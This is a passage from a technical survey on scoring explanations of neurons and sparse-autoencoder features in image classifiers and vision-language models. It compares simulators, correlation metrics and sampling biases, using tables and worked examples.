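| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.124 | 0.092 | 0.187 | 0.292 | 0.377 |
| ResNet-18 (Places365, scenes) | 0.204 | 0.156 | 0.221 | 0.339 | 0.437 |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-100, small images) | – | – | 0.230 | 0.433 | 0.497 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | – | – | 0.172 | 0.324 | 0.349 |
| ViT-L/32 (ImageNet) | – | – | 0.055 | 0.188 | 0.218 |

Linear explanations do better for every classifier, but they have two advantages in this comparison. Each can name several things, with an average of 4.7 for ResNet-50 in the SigLIP version. The algorithm also fits them to activations across all kinds of images, which the test measures, while the older methods aim only to describe the strongest activations. The SigLIP version may have a third advantage, because its explainer and simulator are closely related. Replacing the simulator with a CLIP model lowers all the scores, but linear explanations still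 score highest.

The results for ViT-B/16 are the most relevant to vision-language models, because it is a transformer that divides an image into patches, as LLaVA's image encoder does, and the neurons tested are in its feed-forward layers. Their linear explanations average fewer than two concepts, so the gain over CLIP-Dissect comes largely from choosing better concepts. Some of these neurons score above 0.9, which Oikarinen and Weng never saw in the convolutional networks. About 5% of the ViT-B/16 neurons never fire, which lowers the mean score slightly.

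Explanations also score higher for feed-forward neurons than for entries of the residual stream, the running vector that each transformer block takes as input and adds to. In the last block of ViT-B/16, SigLIP-based linear explanations average 0.349 for feed-forward neurons and 0.146 for residual-stream entries. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that individual residual-stream entries may be no more meaningful than arbitrary directions in the stream, whereas the activation function gives each feed-forward neuron a distinct role.

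In ResNet-50, scores are lower in the earlier blocks:

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.079 | 0.123 |
| MILAN | 0.043 | 0.024 | 0.077 | 0.092 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.067 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.187 |
| Linear, labels | 0.101 | 0.104 | 0.131 | 0.292 |
| Linear, SigLIP | 0.231 | 0.218 | 0.265 | 0.377 |

Oikarinen and Weng give two reasons: neurons in early layers tend to respond to things that are hard to put into words, and the simulator cannot predict activations at particular positions, which matters more in these layers. Almost every photograph contains a diagonal edge somewhere, so the average activation of a neuron that responds to diagonal edges depends little on what the photograph shows. It isn't possible to tell from the table how much each cause contributes.

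### LINE and the same simulator in 2026

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of simulator to check explanations that a language model has improved by trial and error. The language model, Llama 3.1 8B, sees a list of concepts with scores and proposes a new one. An image generator makes five pictures of that concept, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a summary, the highest-scoring concept becomes the explanation.

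For one neuron in a ResNet-50 trained to recognise scenes, the best starting concepts were "pool table", scoring 0.88, and "dumbbell", scoring 0.72. In the third round, the language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46 and remained the best. Across all the classifiers tested, about a quarter of the final explanations were new concepts proposed by the language model, and the rest came from the starting list of ImageNet classes.

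Zaigrajew and colleagues first tested the explanations on generated images. A generated picture of the chosen concept activated the neuron more than a random photograph did in an average of 95% of comparisons. But LINE selects concepts by their activations on generated images, so a test with generated images favours it. They therefore added the SigLIP correlation test, which uses real photographs. The table gives mean correlations over 100 neurons per model. INVERT picks a dataset label that separates a neuron's strong activations from its weak ones, and Describe-and-Dissect summarises captions of top-activating image crops.

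| Model (training data) | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.081 | 0.033 | 0.048 | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 (Places365) | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.057 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.026 | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.008 |
| Mean over six models | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.041 |

LINE has the best overall mean, but its lead over Describe-and-Dissect is small. On both classifiers trained on scenes, Describe-and-Dissect does better.

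All these correlations are far below the 2024 results. CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.187 on the last layer of the ImageNet ResNet-50 in the earlier study and 0.033 here. The two studies sampled different neurons and may have used different word lists for CLIP-Dissect. The simulators may differ too, because Zaigrajew and colleagues describe the predictions as SigLIP similarities and do not mention calibrating them into probabilities. Calibration could have a large effect. With the values from the invented example, similarities of 0.02 and 0.05 both become probabilities below 0.01, so meaningless differences among thousands of irrelevant photographs almost disappear. Without calibration, those differences remain and can outweigh the effect of the few photographs that contain the concept.

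Comparisons within the LINE experiments are safer. Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested the best concept from the starting list, without the search. The search improved the result on generated images from 90% to 95%, but it only raised the mean correlation from 0.045 to 0.047, and on three of the six models the correlation fell. So the concept that makes a neuron fire most strongly may not be the one that best predicts its activations across ordinary photographs. Joining the three best concepts with "and" helped much more, raising the mean correlation to 0.072. As with linear explanations, one phrase was not enough for many neurons.

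### Predicting from captions

A language model can follow a detailed explanation, but unless it also accepts images, it needs a description of the picture. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (September 2026) write this description by captioning the image piece by piece. They explain the features of sparse autoencoders trained on the patch vectors of three image encoders (DINOv2, a ViT and SigLIP), rather than the encoders' own neurons.

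LLaVA 1.5 describes the texture, shapes and colours in each square of a 4 × 4 grid over each image. A language model from Google's Gemma family reads these captions for five top-activating images, along with the feature's activations on a scale of 0 to 10, and writes an explanation. The same model then reads captions from five other top-activating images and five random ones, and predicts an activation for each square. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations over these 160 squares.

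Gemma described one feature as responding to green vegetation, especially the textures, veins and shapes of leaves, grass and plants. Predictions from this explanation scored 0.76. Typical scores were lower and depended heavily on the type of autoencoder. For each type, the table summarises the mean scores for nine combinations of encoder and dataset, with up to 200 features per combination.

| Type of sparse autoencoder | Share of features active at once | Lowest mean | Highest mean | Average of the nine |
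|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 0.151 | 0.355 | 0.257 |
| TopK (keeps only the largest activations) | 20% | 0.023 | 0.162 | 0.079 |
| Matching pursuit (picks features one by one) | 0.8% | 0.275 | 0.433 | 0.346 |

The type of autoencoder with the fewest active features scored best, but the type with an intermediate number scored worst, so sparsity alone does not explain the scores. All the autoencoders reconstructed the encoders' vectors well, including those with hardly any explainable features. Chiaburu and colleagues found that the scores did not correlate strongly with any of the usual measures of autoencoder quality, which researchers often treat as signs of interpretable features.

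The researchers also compared autoencoder features with the individual entries of DINOv2's own vectors, using photographs of birds. In the final layer, the features scored 0.349 on average and the entries 0.276. In an early layer the averages were almost equal, at 0.299 and 0.297, but 181 of the scores for the entries were undefined because both the real and the predicted activations were zero throughout. The researchers excluded these scores, so the 0.297 average covers only the small number of entries that remained.

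Chiaburu and colleagues checked the method against human judgement by asking volunteers to do the same two tasks with the actual images and a simpler scale of 0 to 2. They used 16 people's answers for two features, branches and water. Gemma scored 0.66 and 0.88 on these features, and the volunteers averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Gemma's and the volunteers' scores for individual images had a correlation of 0.62, but with only 14 images the 95% confidence interval is 0.13 to 0.87. The study gives some reassurance about two easily recognised features, both chosen from those with the strongest activations.

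In another check, the researchers shuffled the captions among the squares, and the mean score fell from 0.354 to −0.014, so the simulator was using the captions. But shuffling the captions would ruin the predictions from any explanation, even a vague one. Like Xu and colleagues, Chiaburu and colleagues report no baseline with shuffled explanations. Such a baseline would be useful here because they note that most of the common terms in the explanations are rather generic.

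Captions also discard visual detail, and the fixed grid cuts through objects. A captioning error can cause errors in both the explanation and the simulation. Scores also depend on the language model. On one set of features, the mean score ranged from 0.201 with the smallest Gemma model to 0.354 with a 12-billion-parameter one. Chiaburu and colleagues expect the latest vision-language models to be able to explain and simulate directly from images, but they did not try this.

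### Checking explanations in LLaVA-NeXT

*Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* studies a vision-language model, the 8-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT. Zhang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features on layer 25 of its language model. For each feature, they searched 46,684 images for the five with the highest average activation. To explain the feature, LLaVA-OV-72B, a model about nine times as large as LLaVA-NeXT, was given only the most activated patches of these images.

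Zhang and colleagues scored explanations without predicting activations on new images. A small language model shortened each explanation, for instance from "the feature activates on the train tracks" to "train tracks", and a segmentation model outlined the matching objects. They then measured intersection over union, which is the area shared by the outline and the feature's active region divided by the total area the two cover. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for an exact match. They also used CLIP to measure how well each explanation matched the images, and asked GPT-4o and human judges whether a sample of explanations fitted the active regions.

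| Kind of concept | Overlap with outline | Judged correct by GPT-4o | Judged correct by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 0.20 | 93% | 70% |
| Object | 0.19 | 84% | 85% |
| Part | 0.21 | 90% | 60% |
| Material | 0.39 | 100% | 95% |
| Texture | 0.21 | 85% | 80% |
| Colour | 0.10 | 92% | 60% |
| All | 0.20 | 89% | 75% |

The mean overlap of 0.20 is less impressive than it looks beside the random baseline of 0.005, because the baseline used randomly drawn images. A rarely active feature will be inactive on most of those, so its overlap will be close to zero even if the explanation is right. Another weakness is that Zhang and colleagues measured the overlaps on the same five images that the explainer had seen, not on held-out images.

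Some explanations also scored badly for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. A feature for written words had an overlap of 0.10, although the explanation fitted its active regions. The low figure for colours may partly reflect the difficulty of outlining a colour, but the human judges also accepted only 60% of those explanations. The human sample contained just 60 explanations, each with two judges, so the percentages for single categories are rough.

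In a smaller comparison of 100 features, the mean overlap rose from 0.30 in layer 8 to 0.31 in layer 25 and 0.40 in layer 32. The scores for ResNet-50 also rose with depth. For DINOv2, however, Chiaburu and colleagues found a higher mean in one of the middle layers (0.397) than in the last (0.349).

### Choosing between patches, whole images and captions

The three simulators make different predictions and suit different explanations:

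| | Outlines from Grounded SAM 2 | SigLIP probabilities | Captions and a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0 or 1 for each visual token | One number per image | 0 to 10 for each square of a grid |
| Finest location | 24 × 24 grid in LLaVA 1.5 | None | 4 × 4 grid |
| Test images per neuron or feature | 5 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Suitable explanations | Names of visible things | Words, short phrases and weighted lists | Full sentences |
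| Tested on | Neurons in vision-language models | Neurons in image classifiers | Autoencoder features in image encoders |

SigLIP can judge concepts that have no outline. For example, the linear explanation of one ResNet-50 neuron includes "fluorescent", "diving", "aquarium" and "darkness", and a segmentation model would have trouble segmenting darkness. Captions allow even more complex explanations, such as "lamps that are switched on, but not daylight", if the captioner mentions whether a lamp is lit.

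Only the whole-image test takes little enough computation to include thousands of photographs that nobody selected for a particular neuron. Applying it to a visual neuron in LLaVA 1.5 would require reducing 576 activations, one per image patch, to a single number, and averaging them could hide small objects. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 9 on the five patches that show a lamp and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.08, lower than for a photograph without a lamp where every patch has an activation of 0.1. Taking the highest activation would solve this problem, but a high activation on one unrelated patch could then determine the result.

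Oikarinen and Weng point out that their method isn't limited to whole images. With labels for individual pixels, or with a segmentation model that accepts any phrase, the same weighted sums could predict activations at each position. The main obstacle is the number of probabilities to compute. For 10,000 images and LLaVA 1.5's grid, each concept would need 5.76 million instead of 10,000.

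## What does a correlation score measure, and what does it miss?

The three simulators predict activations in different ways, but the score is always a Pearson correlation. Whether the score would be as high on other images depends on how the researchers chose the test set, and this choice can change the score more than using a different formula would.

### Pattern, scale and offset

Suppose a neuron's activations on four images are 0, 0, 4 and 8, and a simulator predicts 5, 5, 6 and 7. Every prediction is wrong, and two of them indicate moderate activity where there is none. The correlation is still 1, because subtracting 5 from each prediction and multiplying by 4 gives the real activations. Adding a constant to every prediction doesn't change the correlation, and neither does multiplying every prediction by the same positive number.

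Correlation ignores the scale of activations, which is mostly an advantage when scoring neuron explanations. The explanation "lamps" contains no information about whether the neuron outputs 0.3 or 30 on a lamp, so it would be unfair to penalize the simulator for predicting the wrong scale.

A perfect score requires a linear match. If the activations are 1, 2, 3 and 10 and the predictions are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the predictions are in the right order but the correlation is only 0.89. The formula also multiplies each activation's deviation from its mean by the matching prediction's deviation from its mean, so a few strong activations can determine the score of a neuron that is usually inactive.

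### One neuron and two samples

In an invented example, a set of 1,000 images includes 20 pictures of dogs. A neuron's activation is 1 on the dog pictures and 0 on the rest. The explainer writes "animals", which is true of 200 of the images, including the 20 dog pictures, and the simulator predicts 1 for all 200.

The explanation is right on all 20 top-activating images. If we add 20 random images that include four other animals and no dogs, the simulator is wrong on those four, and the correlation over the 40 images is 0.82. On the whole set, the simulator is wrong on 180 images, and the correlation is 0.29.

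A short formula shows where the difference comes from. Let $g$ be the share of the tested images on which the neuron fires, and $p$ the share that fits the explanation. If the explanation fits every image that activates the neuron, and some others as well, the correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{g(1-p)}{p(1-g)}}$$

In the whole set, $g$ is 0.02 and $p$ is 0.2. In the sample of 40, $g$ is 0.5 and $p$ is 0.6, because half the images were chosen because they activate the neuron. The sample therefore makes the neuron seem active far more often than it is, and "animals" seem only slightly too broad.

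An explanation can also be too narrow. Suppose ten of the dogs are spaniels and the explainer writes "spaniels". The table compares the three explanations by several common measures. Recall is the share of activating images that fit the explanation, and precision is the share of fitting images that activate the neuron. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. Intersection over union (IoU) is calculated as it is for outlines, but with image counts instead of areas. AUC is the chance that a random activating image fits the explanation better than a random non-activating one, with ties counted as half.

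| Measure | "dogs" | "spaniels" | "animals" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Correlation, all 1,000 images | 1 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Correlation, 20 top and 20 random | 1 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

Neither recall nor precision is enough by itself, because "dogs" and "animals" have the same recall, and "dogs" and "spaniels" have the same precision. AUC is high for "animals" because most of the inactive images show no animal. Plain accuracy, the share of correct predictions, would be even worse, because an explanation that fits none of the images would score 98%.

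The last two rows use the same formula and the same neuron but rank the explanations differently. "Spaniels" scores well above "animals" on the whole set but well below it on the sample of 40. Top-and-random sampling therefore favours explanations that are too broad over ones that are too narrow.

### A common framework and two tests

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) systematically tests which metrics have such blind spots. It first puts the evaluations from 19 earlier studies into a common form. Each evaluation compares the neuron's activation on every input with how well the explanation fits that input, and a metric turns these two lists of numbers into a score.

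Evaluations then differ only in the metric, the source of the second list, the size of the units (whole images, pixels or tokens), and the choice of inputs. The second list can come from human raters, dataset labels, a model, or the prompts given to an image generator. The visual simulator of Xu and colleagues, for example, uses correlation as the metric, Grounded SAM 2 as the source of the second list, patches as the units, and top-activating images as the inputs.

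In the most common human test, people judge whether a neuron's top-activating images match its explanation, which measures only recall. F1 and IoU always rank explanations in the same order because F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

The two tests start from an explanation that is known or assumed to be correct and then make it less accurate. In the missing-labels test, Oikarinen and colleagues randomly removed half of the list of inputs that fit the explanation, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they added random inputs until the list was twice as long, which imitates one that is too broad. The score should fall in both cases. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons.

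The tests covered eight settings. Four used neurons in the last or next-to-last layers of image classifiers, two used units trained to detect attributes of birds (such as wing colour), and two used the neurons that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL use to predict the next word. None used a vision-language model that produces text. Further tests used idealised neurons that match a concept perfectly and fire on anything from half of the inputs to one in 10,000.

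In a further experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used only neurons of known function, such as a classifier's output neuron for beagles. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate explanation and measured how well the scores separated correct pairs from incorrect ones. This measure is close to 0 for random scores and 1 if every correct pair scores higher than every incorrect one.

The table shows average results for all 18 metrics. The two test columns give the share of real neurons for which the score fell. "Active" inputs activate the neuron strongly, and "fitting" inputs match the explanation.

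| Metric | What it measures | Missing labels | Extra labels | Known functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Linear match over all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | The same without subtracting the means | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | Precision averaged over all levels of recall | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.841 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
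| IoU | Overlap of active and fitting inputs | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| Inverse AUPRC | AUPRC for predicting the concept from the neuron | 99.2% | 95.6% | 0.690 |
| WPMI | Fit of active inputs, less a penalty for common concepts | 95.9% | 58.8% | 0.800 |
| Recall | Share of active inputs that fit | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.672 |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean accuracy on active and inactive inputs | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.798 |
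| AUC | Chance that an active input fits better than an inactive one | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.765 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | Linear match over a biased sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.661 |
| Rank correlation, top-and-random | Match in order over a biased sample | 80.0% | 59.8% | 0.342 |
| Precision | Share of fitting inputs that are active | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.804 |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | Mean accuracy on fitting and other inputs | 64.2% | 99.5% | 0.809 |
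| Inverse AUC | Chance that a fitting input activates the neuron more than another input | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.757 |
| Mean activation difference | Mean activation on fitting inputs minus mean on the rest | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.695 |
| Accuracy | Share of inputs predicted correctly | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.722 |
| Rank correlation | Match in order over all inputs | 64.1% | 49.2% | 0.085 |

Only the first five metrics pass. Oikarinen and colleagues call inverse AUPRC borderline because it fails only for idealised neurons that fire half the time, and WPMI borderline because its result depends on its settings. Rank correlation does badly because most inputs neither activate the neuron nor fit the explanation, and the order of these inputs is largely meaningless.

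Cosine similarity is sensitive to a constant added to every activation, which these tests don't show. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of the bird-attribute units, cosine similarity's result on known functions fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other metrics' results didn't change. Adding a constant makes no difference to what a network can compute, because the next layer can cancel it, so correlation is the safer choice.

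On neurons with known functions, correlation scores 0.877 when calculated over all inputs and 0.661 with top-and-random sampling, where half of the 50 inputs came from the most activating 0.2%. These scores are averages, and the effect of sampling depends on which candidate explanations are compared. When the 1,000 ImageNet classes served as both neurons and candidate explanations, correlation still scored 0.999 with top-and-random sampling. Oikarinen and colleagues then added 400 broader categories, such as "dog" alongside "beagle", and the score fell to 0.44 with top-and-random sampling but only to 0.94 with all inputs. Random examples are enough to rule out "pool table" as an explanation for a beagle neuron, but they rarely include the other dogs that would rule out "dog".

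Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test with the next broader category in WordNet, since real explanations are not random lists. Correlation over all inputs still passed, at 99.6%, and top-and-random correlation still failed, at 70.1%.

These are minimum requirements, so a metric that passes can still be poor. Neurons of known function are also mostly in the final layer and may behave differently from hidden ones. Correlation's lead over AUPRC also depends on perfect labels. AUPRC did better in all three settings where SigLIP judged which concepts were present, for instance scoring 0.75 to correlation's 0.70 on ImageNet with the broader categories. This exception applies directly to simulators, which always work with a model's judgements.

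### Rare activation

Most of the failing metrics fail because neurons rarely activate and concepts rarely appear. The next table shows how much an idealised neuron's score falls when its explanation is twice as broad as it should be. All scores range from 0 to 1.

| Share of inputs that activate the neuron | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all inputs | 0.478 | 0.167 | 0.148 | 0.147 |
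| F1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.334 |
| Accuracy | 0.499 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.493 | 0.029 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

Top-and-random sampling does no harm for a neuron that fires half the time, but for one that fires on 1% of inputs, doubling the breadth of the explanation makes almost no difference to the score. Real data show the same pattern. On the units for bird attributes, where each attribute appears in at least 5% of the photographs, top-and-random correlation passed the extra-labels test with 93% and 94%. It scored 45% on the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, where each class makes up 0.1% of the photographs.

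This follows from the formula in the dog example. If half of the sample consists of activating images and the explanation fits all of them, $g$ is about 0.5 no matter how rarely the neuron fires. The score then depends only on how common the concept is in the dataset. For a neuron that fires on 0.1% of images, an explanation that fits 2% of images is twenty times too broad. That explanation would typically score 0.98 with top-and-random sampling and 0.22 on the full dataset.

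This weakness especially affects scores for sparse-autoencoder features, because those features are designed to activate rarely. It also affects the caption-based scores for image encoders, since half of the test images were top-activating, but not the SigLIP scores for image classifiers.

### Generated images

Tests with generated images have the opposite bias. Researchers generate pictures of the concept and count them as fitting the explanation, while counting ordinary photographs from a dataset as not fitting. Some of those photographs will also contain the concept, so the list of fitting images is incomplete from the start, much like the damaged list in the missing-labels test.

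Researchers therefore tend to use metrics that missing labels hardly affect, such as inverse AUC or the mean activation difference. But scores on these metrics also hardly fall when the explanation is too narrow. In the dog example, every generated picture of a spaniel would activate the neuron fully, so "spaniels" would score as well as "dogs", although it leaves out half of what the neuron responds to. The first test of LINE was of this type, so its high success rate shows that the chosen concepts activate the neurons, but not that they cover everything that does.

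Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated images to measure only precision, and real data to measure recall. Alternatively, a model could check the dataset photographs for the concept too.

### Better samples

Testing every image is expensive if people or slow models have to judge each one. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that having people rate a whole dataset would cost about $600 for a single neuron and explanation. A small random sample doesn't solve this, because it will often contain no examples of the concept.

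They instead oversample informative images, those with both a high activation and a high SigLIP estimate, and correct for this by weighting each chosen image less the more likely it was to be chosen. Estimating the correlation for the full dataset this way takes about 30 times fewer ratings than uniform sampling. Choosing images by the neuron's activations alone worked less well, but still much better than choosing at random.

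In the dog example, each of the 20 random images represents 49 of the 980 images outside the top 20, so it gets a weight of 49, while each top image gets a weight of 1. Weighting lowers the correlation on these 40 images from 0.82 to 0.27, close to the true value of 0.29. The estimate is rough because there are so few random images. If the random sample had included three animals instead of four, the weighted correlation would have been 0.32, and with five it would have been 0.24.

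Another approach is to test explanations on inputs that are likely to expose a mistake. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which concerns language models, tests each explanation on random inactive excerpts and separately on harder ones, where the feature is inactive but a similar feature fires. For a dog neuron, the harder inputs would be photographs of cats and wolves.

Even a well-chosen sample can represent only the dataset it comes from. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), also on language-model features, notes that some features never become active in a given corpus, so the choice of corpus determines which ones researchers can score.

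### High scores under stricter tests

Huang and colleagues searched for errors in OpenAI's best explanations, using 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 wrote 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired on them. They also collected text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the explanation.

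The explanations had an average precision of 0.64, an average recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0, so the original pairings did much better than chance. But the explanations were much less accurate than scores above 0.8 suggest. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and another, explained as four-digit years, fired on 1959 but not on 2003.

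Huang and colleagues explain the low precision with an example. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test could reveal the mistake only if one of its five random excerpts contained "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains that year, the chance is about 0.5%.

Low recall must have a different cause, because anything an explanation leaves out should be visible in the top-activating excerpts. It is probably low because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while the top excerpts contain only the strongest activations. An explanation can correctly describe what activates a neuron most strongly and still be wrong about its many weak activations. It is debatable whether those should count as errors, and a threshold above zero might have given higher recall.

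Within this group, a neuron's original score did not help predict its F1; the correlation between them was −0.1. This is partly to be expected, because the group was selected for scores between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little variation in the original score.

### What this means for patches

None of the studies discussed here reports running the missing-labels and extra-labels tests on patch-level scores for vision-language models, so what follows is inference.

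Even a top-activating image contains inactive patches, so a mask that is too wide lowers the score. If the neuron fires on 5% of the patches and the mask covers those and another 15%, the correlation is 0.46. When scoring uses whole images instead of patches, a test on top-activating images alone measures only recall.

But Xu and colleagues tested only on each neuron's top images, which for the dog neuron would all show dogs. This leaves out images of other animals without dogs, which would show that "animals" is too broad an explanation. On the top images, Grounded SAM 2 would draw nearly the same mask for "animals" as for "dogs", so the two explanations would get nearly the same score unless a photograph also included a cat or a horse.

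Averaging the correlations of individual images, as Xu and colleagues probably did, also hides differences in activation between images. Suppose a neuron has activations of 0, 0, 0 and 8 on the four patches of one image and 0, 0, 0 and 1 on those of another, and the mask covers the last patch in both. The correlation is 1 for each image, so the average is also 1. Over all eight patches together, the correlation is 0.74, because the simulator predicted the same activation for both masked patches.

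Researchers could test for both problems by adding random photographs, pooling the patches and weighting them to match the full dataset.

### Activation is not use

Even a correlation of 1 over every possible image would not show that the neuron affects the model's output. Oikarinen and colleagues consider this effect as important as how the input determines the neuron's activation, but their framework leaves the effect out.

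Huang and colleagues tested how neurons in GPT-2 XL affect its output by swapping activations between inputs. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model continues with 2024. They ran the model on the same sentence with 2000 instead of 2023, recorded the activations of the neurons under study, and inserted them while the model processed the original sentence. If those neurons carry the year that the model uses, the answer should change to 2001.

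They applied this to groups of neurons with explanations about numbers, verbs, time expressions or locations, using tasks such as converting units and naming capitals. Applying it to neurons chosen by OpenAI's explanations and scores changed the answers about as often as applying it to neurons chosen at random. The only exception was numbers, where the effect was still small.

The researchers also chose neurons by how closely their activations followed the relevant words in the test sentences, and these had far larger effects. In the first layer, the best fifth of these neurons accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. Correlation with a concept can therefore help find neurons that matter, at least when researchers measure it on the task's own inputs. But Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron changed the answer.

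No correlation with a neuron's activations can establish whether the neuron affects the model's answers. If a visual neuron fires on exactly the patches that show dogs, the explanation "dogs" scores 1. Setting all the neuron's outgoing weights to zero would stop it from affecting the rest of the model, but its activations would stay the same on every image and "dogs" would still score 1.

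## How much of a low score is the simulator's fault?

The explanations of visual neurons in LLaVA 1.5 score 0.160 on average, and a score that low can have three causes. The neuron may have no short description, perhaps because it is polysemantic. The explanation may be wrong even though a better one exists, as when GPT-4o described the lamp neuron as responding to indoor settings. Or the explanation may be right but the simulator may apply it badly, for instance by outlining the wrong object.

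Oikarinen and Weng list the same possibilities for their image classifiers. They expect better explanations and better simulators to raise scores significantly, but they believe much of the difficulty comes from neurons that have no simple explanation.

Some experiments keep the simulator fixed and change only the explanations, so the differences in score come from the explanations. For the last block of ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect's explanations average 0.190 in a later run, linear explanations limited to one concept average 0.241, and full lists of concepts average 0.377. Choosing a better concept adds about 0.05, and allowing several concepts adds another 0.14. For the feed-forward neurons of ViT-B/16, the same steps add 0.11 and 0.05. The remaining gap to a score of 1 could come from the simulator's mistakes or from activity that no short list describes.

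A simple formula helps to judge how bad a simulator would have to be. Let $e$ be the score that an explanation would get if someone applied it perfectly, and $c$ the correlation between that perfect prediction and the simulator's. If the simulator's mistakes have nothing to do with the neuron, the score is

$$r = e \times c$$

A simulator with $c$ = 0.8 turns a score of 0.20 into 0.16. To turn 0.50 into 0.16, $c$ would have to be 0.32, and the masks would hardly resemble the objects they are supposed to outline. Grounded SAM 2 is unlikely to be that bad at outlining trains, but it could be that bad with phrases that don't name an object.

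### What a mask cannot predict

Even a perfect mask can score badly. If a lamp fills three of eight patches and the neuron fires on only one of them, the correct mask for "lamps" covers all three and scores 0.49.

A lamp might fill 60 of the 576 patches in LLaVA 1.5's grid. If the neuron fires equally on six of those 60 and nowhere else, a correct mask of the lamp scores 0.30. When an object is small compared with the picture, the score is roughly the square root of the share of the object's patches on which the neuron fires.

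This limit alone could explain an average of 0.160 if the objects were large. When an object fills half the picture, the score falls to 0.16 if the neuron fires on about 14 of the object's 288 patches. For the lamp, which covers 60 patches, the neuron would have to fire on fewer than two. That conflicts with Xu and colleagues' rule that a visual neuron must have at least five active patches in most of the top images.

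A low score can come from the explanation or the neuron rather than the mask. If the active patch is always the bulb, "lamps" is too broad and "light bulbs" would score better. If the active patch varies from picture to picture, no phrase will predict it, and a person who outlined the lamp by hand would also score 0.49. Attention layers mix information between patches, so a neuron could well respond to a whole lamp but activate on only one or two of the lamp's patches.

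The mask is clearly at fault where activations vary predictably. In an invented example, the lamp covers patches 3 to 5 of eight, and the neuron's activations are 2, 9 and 2 there and 0 elsewhere. The mask scores 0.72. A simulator that predicted 5, 10 and 5, based on the reasonable guess that activations fade towards the edge, would score 0.94.

### Explanations without an outline

Grounded SAM 2 can outline "trains" or "cakes", but GPT-4o also writes explanations about actions, relations and scenes.

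Xu and colleagues present "people holding or interacting with objects" as an improved explanation. In a photograph of five people, each filling 4% of the image, a neuron might fire only on the one holding a phone. The explanation would be right, but a segmentation model may well outline all five people, which would give a score of 0.41. The vaguer explanation "people" would produce the same mask, so GPT-4o's added detail about holding objects would not improve the score.

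Relations are also difficult, because "a cup on a table" could refer to the cup, the table or both. Scene types such as "airports" or "indoor settings" tend to apply to the whole picture. A mask of the whole picture gives no score, and a mask of some typical object in the scene is a guess about what the explainer meant. The guess sometimes works, as with the explanation about groups of people gathered together, which scored well, presumably because outlining the people was enough.

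Xu and colleagues don't report scores separately for each kind of explanation. If explanations that name objects scored much higher than those about actions or scenes, the simulator would be a likely cause of the lower scores, although neurons for actions might also be harder to explain.

### Changing the simulator

Oikarinen and Weng tested this more directly by changing the simulator while keeping the neurons and explanations the same. For two image classifiers, they used a CLIP model instead of SigLIP to judge which concepts each photograph contains. The table shows the mean scores for the last block.

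| Explanation method | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ResNet-50, CLIP | ResNet-18, SigLIP | ResNet-18, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.079 | 0.156 | 0.128 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.100 | 0.204 | 0.163 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.173 | 0.221 | 0.195 |
| Linear, labels | 0.292 | 0.255 | 0.339 | 0.283 |
| Linear, SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.296 | 0.437 | 0.315 |

The methods rank in the same order in all four columns, but every score falls, by 8% to 28%. Only the simulator changed, so it accounts for the whole drop. Oikarinen and Weng attribute the drop to CLIP being a weaker model and less suited to images that show several things.

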